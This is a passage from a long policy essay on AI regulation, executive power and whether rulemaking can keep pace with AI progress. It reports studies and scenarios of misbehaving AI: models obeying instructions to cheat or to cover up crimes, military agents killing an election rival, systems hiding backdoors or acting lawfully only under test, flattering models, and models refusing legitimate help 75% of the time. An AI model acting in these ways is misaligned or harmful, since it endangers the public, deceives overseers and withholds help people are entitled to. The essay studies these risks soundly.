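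*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even less independence in a panel of models from seven families, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 models and found that mixing families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. A court and an agency that bought different products could therefore miss the same flaw.

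Accurate tools can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that an overseer may correctly verify a claim and still draw the wrong conclusion because of how an AI system framed the evidence. Caputo sees this danger in chatbots run by agencies, and wants agencies to present the strongest case for the alternatives. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of 4,551 judgments on compliance tasks, found that elaborate records of procedure led some AI overseers to confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make overseers miss errors. An agency that documented its procedures at length might therefore look less reliable to such an overseer.

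Caputo's most ambitious hope is that AI systems will one day check the substance of other systems' decisions well enough for the law to drop some procedural requirements. Supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors is a general problem that researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Caputo calls this part of the argument speculative, and the three proposals do not depend on it.

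Objections to the nearer proposals have reasonable answers. Millions of agency decisions now get no outside review, so an imperfect check may still be an improvement. Auditors can test the tools on old cases with known answers. If a summary cites a page of the record, a clerk can check that page. But the clerk won't see pages that the summary left out, and courts have always relied on the opposing party to object to such omissions. A large AI developer will have its own lawyers and models to search the record, while a union or a neighbourhood group may have only the agency's chatbot.

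## The view that traditional agencies are too weak to govern AI

Caputo's three devices help outsiders check an expert agency, but they help much less if the agency doesn't understand its subject either. A second group of writers expects this problem with frontier AI, because the companies know far more than the state and move much faster. Some want new institutions that would let the state catch up, while others think it should attempt less.

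Gillian Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains why the gap between what developers and outsiders know is wider for AI than it was for earlier technologies. A safety agency can buy a car and crash it, read the patents, and rely on physics that any university teaches. AI developers keep their methods secret, no established science predicts what a larger model will be able to do, and academic researchers cannot afford to build a frontier model. An outsider can question a finished model but cannot tell how often users ask similar questions or whether the company has since changed the model. The railroad commission had an easier task because any merchant with a freight bill knew what the railroad had charged. However, a government can compel access that a university can only request, so part of the gap exists because legislators have chosen not to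 require that access.

### How AI could produce an absent state

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the broader argument that institutions are shaped by the costs of monitoring people and bargaining with them. The economist Ronald Coase used such costs to explain why companies employ staff instead of hiring a contractor for every task, and Hammond applies the idea to governments. Some evidence comes from Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso's study of the federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railroads and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. Railroads therefore helped make large agencies possible, as well as giving the government something to regulate.

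AI could lower the cost of monitoring again, but Hammond expects private organisations to gain more from it than governments, because private organisations adopt technology faster and the Constitution does not bind them in the same way. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment would let a criminal suspect refuse it, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of an employee's face. A federal law already forbids employers from requiring lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it against a hidden recording.

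AI could also remove some of the reasons for having regulators by making bargaining easier. Governments tax or restrict pollution partly because a factory cannot negotiate with every neighbour. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) suggests that AI agents could handle the negotiation and enforce the result. It uses the term "absent Leviathan" for a state too weak to provide basic services, keep order or protect rights, which is the opposite danger to despotism in Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor.

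In a later essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond imagines how the United States might get there by the 2030s. In his scenario, agencies lose track of economic activity, AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that audits collapse, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. People turn to private arbitrators and to platforms that vouch for the safety of food and workplaces. The federal government becomes "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts".

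Hammond calls this informed speculation about a government that hardly adapts. The essay's main precedent, New York's taxis, is weaker than it looks. Their share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years as Uber and Lyft grew, which Hammond describes as a shift from a public commission to private platforms. The platforms did take over much of the taxi commission's work, but they remained under its authority. The commission also licenses ride-hailing drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of their vehicles and set minimum pay. Bullock and colleagues are less certain than Hammond about the direction of change, since AI could instead give officials an unprecedented view of society and push the state towards despotism.

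### Registers of models and agents

Hadfield's remedy starts with "legal infrastructure", the institutions and processes that produce rules. One proposal is a national register of frontier models. A developer would report how much computing power and data went into a model, how many parameters it has, what tests the developer ran and what it knows about the risks. Registration would not require passing any test, and the government would keep the report confidential.

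Buyers would help enforce the register. A business that used an unregistered model could face a penalty, just as an employer can for failing to check that a new hire has permission to work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not looked for, officials could suspend the registration of the models concerned, and customers would have to stop using them. Suspension would do little about a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, because that model has no buyers.

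Hadfield proposes a second register, for AI agents, which carry out plans with little supervision. It would link each agent to a responsible person or company, so that anyone the agent cheated would know whom to sue. Company law solved a similar problem by making each business register an address and a person who accepts legal papers, so plaintiffs don't have to track down the shareholders. If legislatures one day let agents own property and be sued themselves, the register would record their assets.

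Both registers are information-forcing laws of the kind Caputo favours, so Hadfield and Caputo hardly disagree on disclosure. They disagree about who should write and enforce the technical rules.

### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a regulatory market, in which government sets required outcomes and licenses private regulators that compete to achieve them. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.) *Regulatory Markets* argues that governments cannot write technical rules for AI fast enough, and that when they leave the job to industry standards bodies, company engineers end up deciding contested questions, such as how to measure discrimination. The public may also be unable to read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the documents.

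Their main example is the risk that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would first announce a date by which every frontier model developer must have a contract with a licensed regulator. It would require high confidence that the model does not add to what terrorists could do without it, but would not prescribe the tests. Experts at a licensing agency would examine the firms that apply to be regulators, decide what counts as high confidence, and revise that judgment as methods improve.

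Each developer would then choose a regulator and pay its fees. The regulator would design the tests, try to make the model give dangerous help, and require changes if the model did so. It could also impose fines if the government authorised it to. A developer in good standing with its regulator would also be in good standing with the government, which would penalise developers that had no regulator. Developers could switch regulators, which would give regulators a reason to make their methods cheaper and less burdensome. In theory, regulators could not win clients by being lenient, because the government would keep checking whether those clients met the required outcome.

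If a regulator fell short, the government could attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it, and the clients would move to a competitor. The scheme needs several regulators because a government can't credibly threaten to close the only one. Hadfield compares the scheme to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitor, and the SEC does not supervise it by measuring outcomes.

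Legislators have begun to borrow parts of this design. California's Senate Bill 813, signed in September 2026, provides for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, so it lacks the compulsion that Hadfield and Clark consider essential. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that Congress has not passed, is closer to their model. Under the bill, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a Commerce Department official would license and oversee the verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan was adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the company followed it.

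### The precedent of the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and their record before 2008 shows how private oversight can fail. Clark and Hadfield describe this history in an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). At first, investors paid for the grades. In the 1930s, governments began to forbid banks from buying low-graded bonds. In 1973 the SEC tied the amount of liquid assets that brokers must hold to grades from a few recognised agencies, and rules for insurance and pensions soon relied on the same agencies. Borrowers then needed good grades to sell bonds to much of the financial system. During the 1970s the agencies also began to charge borrowers instead of investors, so they were paid by the same borrowers who needed good grades from them.

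The SEC recognised credit rating agencies without supervising their work, and it shielded them from lawsuits by people who had relied on their ratings. Courts accepted the agencies' argument that a rating was an opinion, which free-speech law protects. Two agencies gave Orange County, California, their highest rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994. A 2006 reform gave the SEC more power over the agencies but expressly barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In the financial crisis two years later, the agencies very quickly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top rating to junk.

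Clark and Hadfield reply that the government never regulated these private overseers. In a regulatory market, the government would set outcomes for them, limit any one firm's share of the market, and keep a real threat of removal. That threat was missing in finance, where officials could hardly remove a major agency because so many rules relied on its grades. Hadfield adds that a private regulator loses all its business if it loses its licence. On this view, companies are probably no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and perhaps less likely.

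Medical device regulation offers a more encouraging precedent. Under a programme that became fully operational in 2017, the United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan accept a single inspection by a private auditor whom the manufacturer pays. Officials watch some of these inspections to check the auditors. By August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers had grown from 222 to 2,711. This growth is evidence of demand rather than safety, and Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to judge the results. The programme also avoids the hardest part of their proposal, because auditors may work from detailed government standards instead of broad outcomes.

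Regulators of frontier AI are hard to judge by outcomes. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, so the SEC could have compared the rating agencies' grades with actual defaults. No government wants to assess an AI regulator by waiting to see whether terrorists build a weapon. Officials would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The reason for creating the market was that government lacked technical knowledge, but the licensing agency would need much of that knowledge to judge the tests.

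The number of companies is another problem. Hadfield and Clark expect that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies, but only a few companies build frontier models. If five developers each hired a different regulator, every regulator would depend on a single client. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market.

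Some voluntary testing already depends on AI developers. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news report on Senator McNerney's website, describes an investigation by METR, an independent group that tests AI models, into an attack in which an OpenAI model took part. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one it was investigating. A less scrupulous investigator might go easy on a developer to avoid losing such a supplier, though this does not show that METR did.

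The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and help fund them. If such a body also collected the developers' fees and assigned the evaluators, no evaluator would need to please a client. But this arrangement would also remove much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive.

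Finally, regulatory markets need a strong state. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of these markets, assumes a government powerful enough to make every AI company hire a regulator before deploying its systems. If Hammond is right about where power is going, that assumption may fail. A government too weak to control five developers may also be unable to close a regulator that several of them rely on.

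### The case for regulating less

In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson reject both a new agency and a licence for powerful models. They wrote it soon after senators had discussed such a licence with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The title refers to approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and get a regulator's permission before releasing it, as drug companies must with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

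Thierer and Chilson's first objection concerns expertise. Legislators create a specialised agency when a problem needs specialised knowledge, but AI has uses in every industry, and its risks in policing have little in common with its risks in music. Officials in transport and medicine already understand their own fields. An agency with power over every use of AI would have to duplicate the expertise of all the existing agencies, and would become what Thierer and Chilson call a "shadow legislator".

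People who hold this view expect the leading companies to shape any licensing system and use it to burden smaller rivals and open-source developers. Developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so many official audits would be out of date before anyone finished them. No auditor can find a scientifically correct way for a system to rank accuracy, safety and other values.

Thierer and Chilson would start with existing law and correct problems one use at a time. The highway safety agency can already recall a dangerous car, whatever software it runs. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue deceptive products, and injured people can sue. Where a serious risk remained, legislators would first strengthen the agency that knows the industry. Thierer and Chilson rely on ordinary liability and oppose expanding it for AI developers. They count 2.1 million federal civilian workers and think the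 government has plenty of capacity to deal with particular uses of AI, but they have doubts about a single regulator for the underlying technology.

This approach suits harms that are visible, limited and within a familiar field, such as a fault in a self-driving car. It is much less convincing when the danger lies in the general-purpose model. Thierer and Chilson say the United States has never had a regulator for general-purpose technologies such as software and computers. Hadfield gives electricity as a counterexample, because governments regulate both the supply and the appliances that use it.

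Liability also has limits, because it compensates people only after they are harmed, as in the Revere train crash. A large enough disaster could cost more than any AI developer owns, and people who sue would have to prove what went wrong inside a system the company keeps secret. Correcting mistakes case by case therefore depends on disclosure, yet Thierer and Chilson also oppose mandatory audits and impact assessments. Their warning about capture is stronger than their case for liability, and it also applies to regulatory markets, since large developers would be the private regulators' most valuable customers.

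### What happens to the checks

Private regulators would also need checks on their power. The APA and the Freedom of Information Act bind government agencies, so a developer that a private regulator had treated unfairly could not ordinarily use the APA to challenge the decision, and a journalist could not demand the regulator's files. Hammond counts it as an advantage of private organisations that they "aren't obligated to respect your rights in the same way as governments". People who dislike a casino's rules can go elsewhere, but a developer in a regulatory market must have some licensed regulator, and members of the public whom a lax regulator puts at risk have no contract with it that they could cancel.

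The older checks would still apply to the agency that grants the licences. Under the APA, an agency must generally give a licence-holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking a licence, with exceptions for wilful misconduct and public safety. The private regulator could then sue and argue that the evidence was insufficient, as the Louisville and Nashville Railroad did over its freight rates. These protections matter because officials might want to punish a regulator for being too strict with a favoured company. But they would also make it slower to close a bad regulator, and the whole market depends on the threat of closure.

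The New Deal's industrial codes, which trade associations often drafted, are a closer precedent for Hadfield and Clark's plan than the railroads are. The plan improves on the codes by separating the regulator from the industry and giving the regulator a public goal. But whoever decides what "high confidence" means is in effect writing the rule. In their example, an expert group would decide this while assessing licence applicants, and the public would not ordinarily get to comment as it can on a proposed rule.

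## The view that AI would free the executive from its checks

Hammond worries that AI will leave the state too weak to supervise anyone, but other legal scholars expect it to give the executive branch, and the president in particular, more power than anyone can restrain. They think the precedents are misleading because earlier governments needed large numbers of people to use their new powers. The Office of Price Administration could not ration goods in wartime without clerks and investigators. They worked slowly, could refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it, and had time to pursue only some violations. These limits may have provided some of the restraint that historians credit to courts and procedures.

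In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) applies this argument to the presidency. The title refers to the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023), in *The Diffuse Executive*, call this "an exacting ideal", since no president can direct every official, and the theory relies on the power to dismiss those who disobey. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the real obstacle was always practical, because one person cannot follow the work of nearly three million employees. President Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders "and nothing will happen", but AI could make a president's orders effective.

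### Five ways AI could strengthen a president

Rozenshtein describes five mechanisms. Four expand what a president can do, and the last increases the president's control over how officials do it.

Courts have usually deferred to presidents in a crisis, and the main limit on emergency power was that crises ended. AI could help foreign attackers threaten power grids and banks continuously, which would justify permanent emergency measures. Surveillance that began during a two-day attack might never stop. But more than 40 declared national emergencies were already in force when Rozenshtein spoke, so this limit had failed long before AI could affect it.

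On this view, AI could also weaken a check on the executive by making near-complete enforcement of the law possible. Limited staff and money have forced officials to choose which violations to pursue, a freedom known as enforcement discretion. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, the Supreme Court cited those limits as one reason for courts to defer to agencies' decisions not to enforce. If software could identify every overstayed visa and start a case against each person, a president might argue that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully permits this, or even requires it. Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would reserve them for serious cases, so full enforcement could make an unchanged statute much more severe. It is unclear whether agencies and courts could handle that many cases.

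AI could also help a president dominate public information. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict other people's speech, but doesn't limit how much the government itself says. Until now, producing messages has taken time and staff. During a scandal, an AI system could tell one voter that a congressional investigation threatens police funding and their neighbour that it is a partisan attack. Rozenshtein offers no evidence on how many people such messages would persuade, though this mechanism depends heavily on that number.

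Rozenshtein adopts the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for a national security AI system that nobody can fully explain, inside a secret government programme. In one imagined case, a foreign system probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m., and within three minutes an American system has disabled foreign military networks. The president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN. Congress loses control in this example, but the president does too, so giving the executive branch more power does not always give the president more.

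The remaining mechanism would address that problem by training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model. An official drafting a rule on wetlands permits might then have to consult the model, even if the president had never thought about wetlands. As an example of early steps, Rozenshtein cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, which reportedly used Meta's Llama 2 model to review federal employees' replies to its emails. Rozenshtein later acknowledged not knowing how far that effort got.

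In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) thinks a president would gain more from AI that brings information up from the agencies than from AI that passes the president's preferences down to them. The president would consult one central model, connected to specialised agents that read data from across government. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, warns that a model that flatters its user could create an echo chamber in the Oval Office. Congress could pay for the system on condition that it keeps records of the president's questions and its answers. The two designs could also work together, since a president who wants to control distant offices needs to know what they are doing.

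### When software replaces officials

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe four risks of replacing human officials with AI. The most obvious is less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders. Officials who refuse an unlawful order have some legal protection, and those who obey one may face prosecution under a later president. Officials may also refuse because of their moral or political convictions. An AI system has none of these reasons to refuse unless someone builds them in.

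Scandals might also stay hidden. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. By default, an AI system built to protect government secrets would not leak them, so officials might give it their most controversial work.

An agency could also complete an automated action before a court could stop it. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to sue when railroads ignored its orders, but an agency whose software could freeze a bank account would not need the owner to comply. The owner could seek compensation afterwards, but winning money from the federal government is hard, and money may not repair the harm.

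The last of the four risks is unclear attribution. If an AI system hacked a politician's computer without revealing who operated it, the victim might not know whom to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect the executive to gain more from AI than Congress or the courts, because it has more tasks to automate and a single leader to direct them. Congress is adopting the technology too, sometimes carelessly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's answer, including the time stamp, into the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. Luna replied that most staff use such tools. Even if these tools speed up drafting, they will not by themselves help hundreds of legislators agree to confront a president.

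Experiments support the concern about obedience. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. About half of the human agents told to cheat fully refused, although they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed. In related experiments, participants could get a machine to cheat without asking it to in words, by setting its goal on a dial between accuracy and profit. Only about 15% chose complete honesty, compared with 95% who were honest when reporting rolls themselves. A president's staff might likewise set an aggressive target without giving an illegal order. The stakes were a few cents and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show what can happen when models are not designed to refuse, rather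 than how every current model behaves.

### The despotic Leviathan

Bullock, Hammond and Krier call the opposite of the absent Leviathan a "despotic Leviathan", and they examine how highly capable AI could produce one. They start with individual decisions, some of which better systems might make fairer. The Internal Revenue Service, for example, audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because its crude automation can handle their simple returns. A more capable system could consider a claimant's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But if many agencies use the same model, one error could spread to all of them.

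Bullock and colleagues are especially concerned that AI could concentrate control within organisations. Building an agency around one AI system, instead of spreading judgment among many officials, gives more control to whoever sets the system's rules. Unless the designers deliberately provide for other people's input, a few people will end up making most decisions, which could happen even if the system worked exactly as intended.

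AI could also change how citizens tell government what they want. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", models that simulate a person's political views and speak for that person when they lack time. These could bring more people into public decisions, but whoever controls the models could distort what citizens appear to want. The models' comments in the *DOCKET* experiment were mild, which gives this worry some support, because a government could mistake mildness for consent or exploit it.

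### Whether friction was the constraint

The argument assumes that human friction limited power, that AI will remove the friction, and that nothing else will take its place.

History supports the first assumption only in part. Judges, not reluctant staff, stopped the early railroad commission from setting rates. Human officials carried out the internment of Japanese Americans during World War II, and the Supreme Court upheld it. Soldiers committed the crimes at My Lai and Abu Ghraib, and the human check that eventually worked was that people disclosed them. These cases suggest that losing people who leak could matter more than losing people who refuse. However, when officials quietly talk a president out of an order, there is little public record of it, so a list of famous scandals probably understates how often refusal worked.

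The law professor Jack Goldsmith, in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI will remove as much friction as Rozenshtein expects. One example is the second strike in an American attack on a suspected drug boat in September 2025. President Trump later said he would not have wanted that strike, but Rozenshtein guessed from Trump's past conduct that he would have approved it. A model trained on both the statements and the conduct would have had to choose between them. Goldsmith also points out that a president can learn new facts from discussion among departments, and he questions whether the government could build such a system within five years.

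Rozenshtein replied that the model need not be perfect, only better than human subordinates at carrying out the president's wishes. Such a model would matter most in distant offices that no political appointee watches. An agency could already score asylum applications with a model and make it stricter or more lenient to suit the president. Rozenshtein also made a narrower claim, that even a 10% increase in presidential power would be serious, which Goldsmith found much easier to accept. This claim is more convincing, but it weakens the case against the precedents. If AI extends presidential control by degrees, as the telegraph did for Abraham Lincoln, the history of earlier expansions is still relevant.

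The assumption that nothing will replace friction is the hardest to judge. Courts, Congress and elections would still exist. But court orders take effect because officials obey them, and congressional committees learn much of what they know from officials' testimony, so formal checks depend on some of the people whom AI might replace. Software could make government easier to inspect, because it can record every step of a decision, while an official's motive may go unrecorded. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government systems could comply with court orders automatically or send reports directly to congressional committees. Such substitutes seem possible, but a president could veto a law requiring them, or interpret it narrowly if it passed.

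### Whether bureaucratic resistance is democratic

Some of this friction may not deserve protection, because the civil servants who delay an elected president's lawful policies are themselves unelected. Goldsmith asked why greater control by an elected president should count as dictatorship if the AI system obeys the law. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) also calls the bureaucracy unaccountable, but warns that automation will entrench it further.

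Elections are a limited check on particular abuses. The Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight* points out that voters judge presidents on their general record, and that a second-term president doesn't face them again. The article still argues that presidential control provides more accountability than independent agencies do. Rozenshtein answers that the president, Congress and the civil service together may express the public's wishes better than the president alone, and asks people to imagine a president they oppose having the same power.

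Much of this disagreement comes from grouping unlawful orders with unpopular ones, as O'Keefe and colleagues do in their list of risks. An election gives a president a good claim to have officials carry out lawful policies that those officials dislike, but no authority to break the law. The task is to preserve resistance to unlawful orders without giving every official, or every AI system, a veto over policy.

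### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI systems that serve the people in charge of them but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits the person they serve. In one scenario, a president losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. A law-following system would refuse, but these agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

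The idea comes from the law on people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, explains that this law assumes a human agent still has their own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without rights. They think the case for this is strongest in government, where officials and agencies often have immunity from lawsuits.

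*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress could make legal compliance by AI systems a condition of funding. Before deploying a system, an agency would have to show, using a test specified in advance, that the system follows core constitutional and criminal law. The system would not have to obey every minor regulation perfectly.

Some models already refuse illegal orders reliably in particular tests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed AI agents in a company whose chief executive told them to help cover up crimes. The agents complied in most runs, but o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, while GLM 4.7 always complied. Whether a model obeys illegal orders therefore depends partly on how its developer designs it, and an official who wanted an obedient model could look for a supplier willing to provide one.

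Getting an AI system to refuse illegal orders is much harder when the law is contested than when the order is to commit murder or a cover-up. Many offences depend on a person's intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) finds no straightforward way to apply the concept of intent to AI. Someone must also decide what the law means. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel gives legal opinions to the executive branch, and a president could try to use a biased opinion to authorise an abuse. A human official might still resign or alert Congress, but an AI system trained to accept the office's opinions would carry out the order.

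Too much obedience to rules is another danger. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models from seven families would help users get around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, and the models refused in 75% of cases, often even after discussing what was wrong with the rule. The study tested help for ordinary users rather than decisions by agencies, but it suggests that a system which reliably refuses to break rules may lack a clerk's judgment about when a rule makes no sense.

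Verification may be the largest obstacle. A system could behave lawfully during tests but not afterwards, or contain a backdoor that removes its restrictions when someone enters a secret phrase. An agency testing a system it wanted would have little reason to look hard for either problem. A system that refuses an order only partly replaces a conscientious official if nobody outside hears about the refusal, because whoever gave the order can try another system.

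### Overseeing AI and governing with it

Most of these dangers come from the government's own use of AI, rather than from its oversight of AI companies. A law that makes a developer report its safety tests doesn't give the president a tool for reading federal employees' emails, and a president doesn't need a new regulator to obtain one. Llama 2 was openly available, so Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using it.

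Government use of AI is growing quickly while the White House tells agencies to cut restrictions on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that agencies listed 77% more active uses at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cautions that agencies report these figures themselves and that clearer instructions explain some of the growth. DOGE introduced an AI tool to help choose regulations to remove, which Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) cites as an example of AI serving a president's aims. Leaving frontier AI companies unregulated would not have prevented any of these developments.

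Oversight could still increase executive power. In the abstract of a paper published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), Rozenshtein predicts that the government will create broad emergency powers to manage AI crises. A president could use such powers for other purposes. Authority over AI suppliers could also strengthen the executive. Schneier on Security's *AI and Civil Service Purges* warns that AI moves discretion from many civil servants to a few companies, which political leaders can pressure and which can alter their models without outsiders noticing. A company that needs a licence to release its next model might struggle to refuse if officials ask for a government version with fewer restrictions.

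The risk therefore depends on which powers officials receive. Hadfield's confidential register would give them information but little control over how a model behaves. Authority to suspend or license models would give them leverage over the companies. Emergency authority to take control of models would come closest to giving the executive the tools Rozenshtein fears.

Some oversight would also protect against executive abuse, because finding a backdoor in a government system may require examining how its developer trained it. Congress could give that work to its own Government Accountability Office and keep it separate from any agency that licenses developers, so that officials with leverage over a developer would not also certify that its model refuses unlawful orders.

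## Whether slow checks can work on a fast technology

Auditors who answer to Congress are harder for a president to pressure than an agency's own staff, but they work slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took from March 2025 to August 2026 to complete *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study of how often agencies skip public comment. Its figures stop in January 2025, and AI developers had released several generations of models by the time Congress could read them.

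People who call the law too slow for AI often treat three speeds as one: how fast the technology changes, how fast a regulator can respond, and how fast an outsider can stop a regulator that misuses its power. A remedy for one delay can make another worse. An agency that writes rules without consulting anyone will keep up with AI more easily, but the public loses its chance to object before a rule takes effect and must rely on courts and auditors afterwards.

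### How fast AI is changing

A common measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a large set of tasks and records how long each one takes. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer for humans. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

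A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. Ordinary jobs are messier, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot simply replace an employee for a day.

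The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in horizon also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

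Real work may also lag behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked some of them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But progress could speed up further. A separate METR assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

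The doubling time is therefore decent evidence of how quickly models improve at well-defined technical work, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they become dangerous, which matters more to a regulator.

### How long agencies take to write rules

GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined sixteen important rules, chosen at random from those that four agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took an average of just over four years from the start of work to the final rule. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. A rule on the drug labels that physicians read took nearly fourteen years, while a rule on human space flight, a new technology at the time, took less than two. GAO warned that the sample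 did not represent all agencies or rules, and the agencies had to estimate when they had started.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, used a larger data set, the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned rules. Its *Unsafe Delays* (2016) covers "economically significant" rules, those with the largest effects on the economy. Such rules completed in 2015 took 3.4 years on average, the longest for any full year since 1996, and those completed in the first part of 2016 took 3.8. The usual average was 2.4 years, according to the group's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* explains that the study counted from a rule's first appearance in the agenda, so it missed any earlier research. This may explain part of the gap between its average and GAO's.

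If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a rule that took 30 months would span about eight doublings, and one that took 48 months would span about thirteen. A 30-day review before release, the longest described in the June 2026 executive order, would span about a quarter of a doubling. The table also shows the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Period | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Doublings at 7 months each |
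|---|---|---|---|
| Review before a model's release | 30 days | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Economically significant rule, roughly Public Citizen's average | 30 months | 8 | 4 |
| Average rule in GAO's 2009 sample | 48 months | 13 | 7 |
| A ten-year wait for a new check | 120 months | 33 | 17 |

This is an extrapolation, and its larger figures shouldn't be taken literally. Thirteen doublings from 27 hours would give a task that takes one person more than a century of working time, which nobody has a way to test. But even if progress slows to the older rate, models will probably be very different by the time an agency finishes a rule it starts work on today.

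### Which rules go out of date

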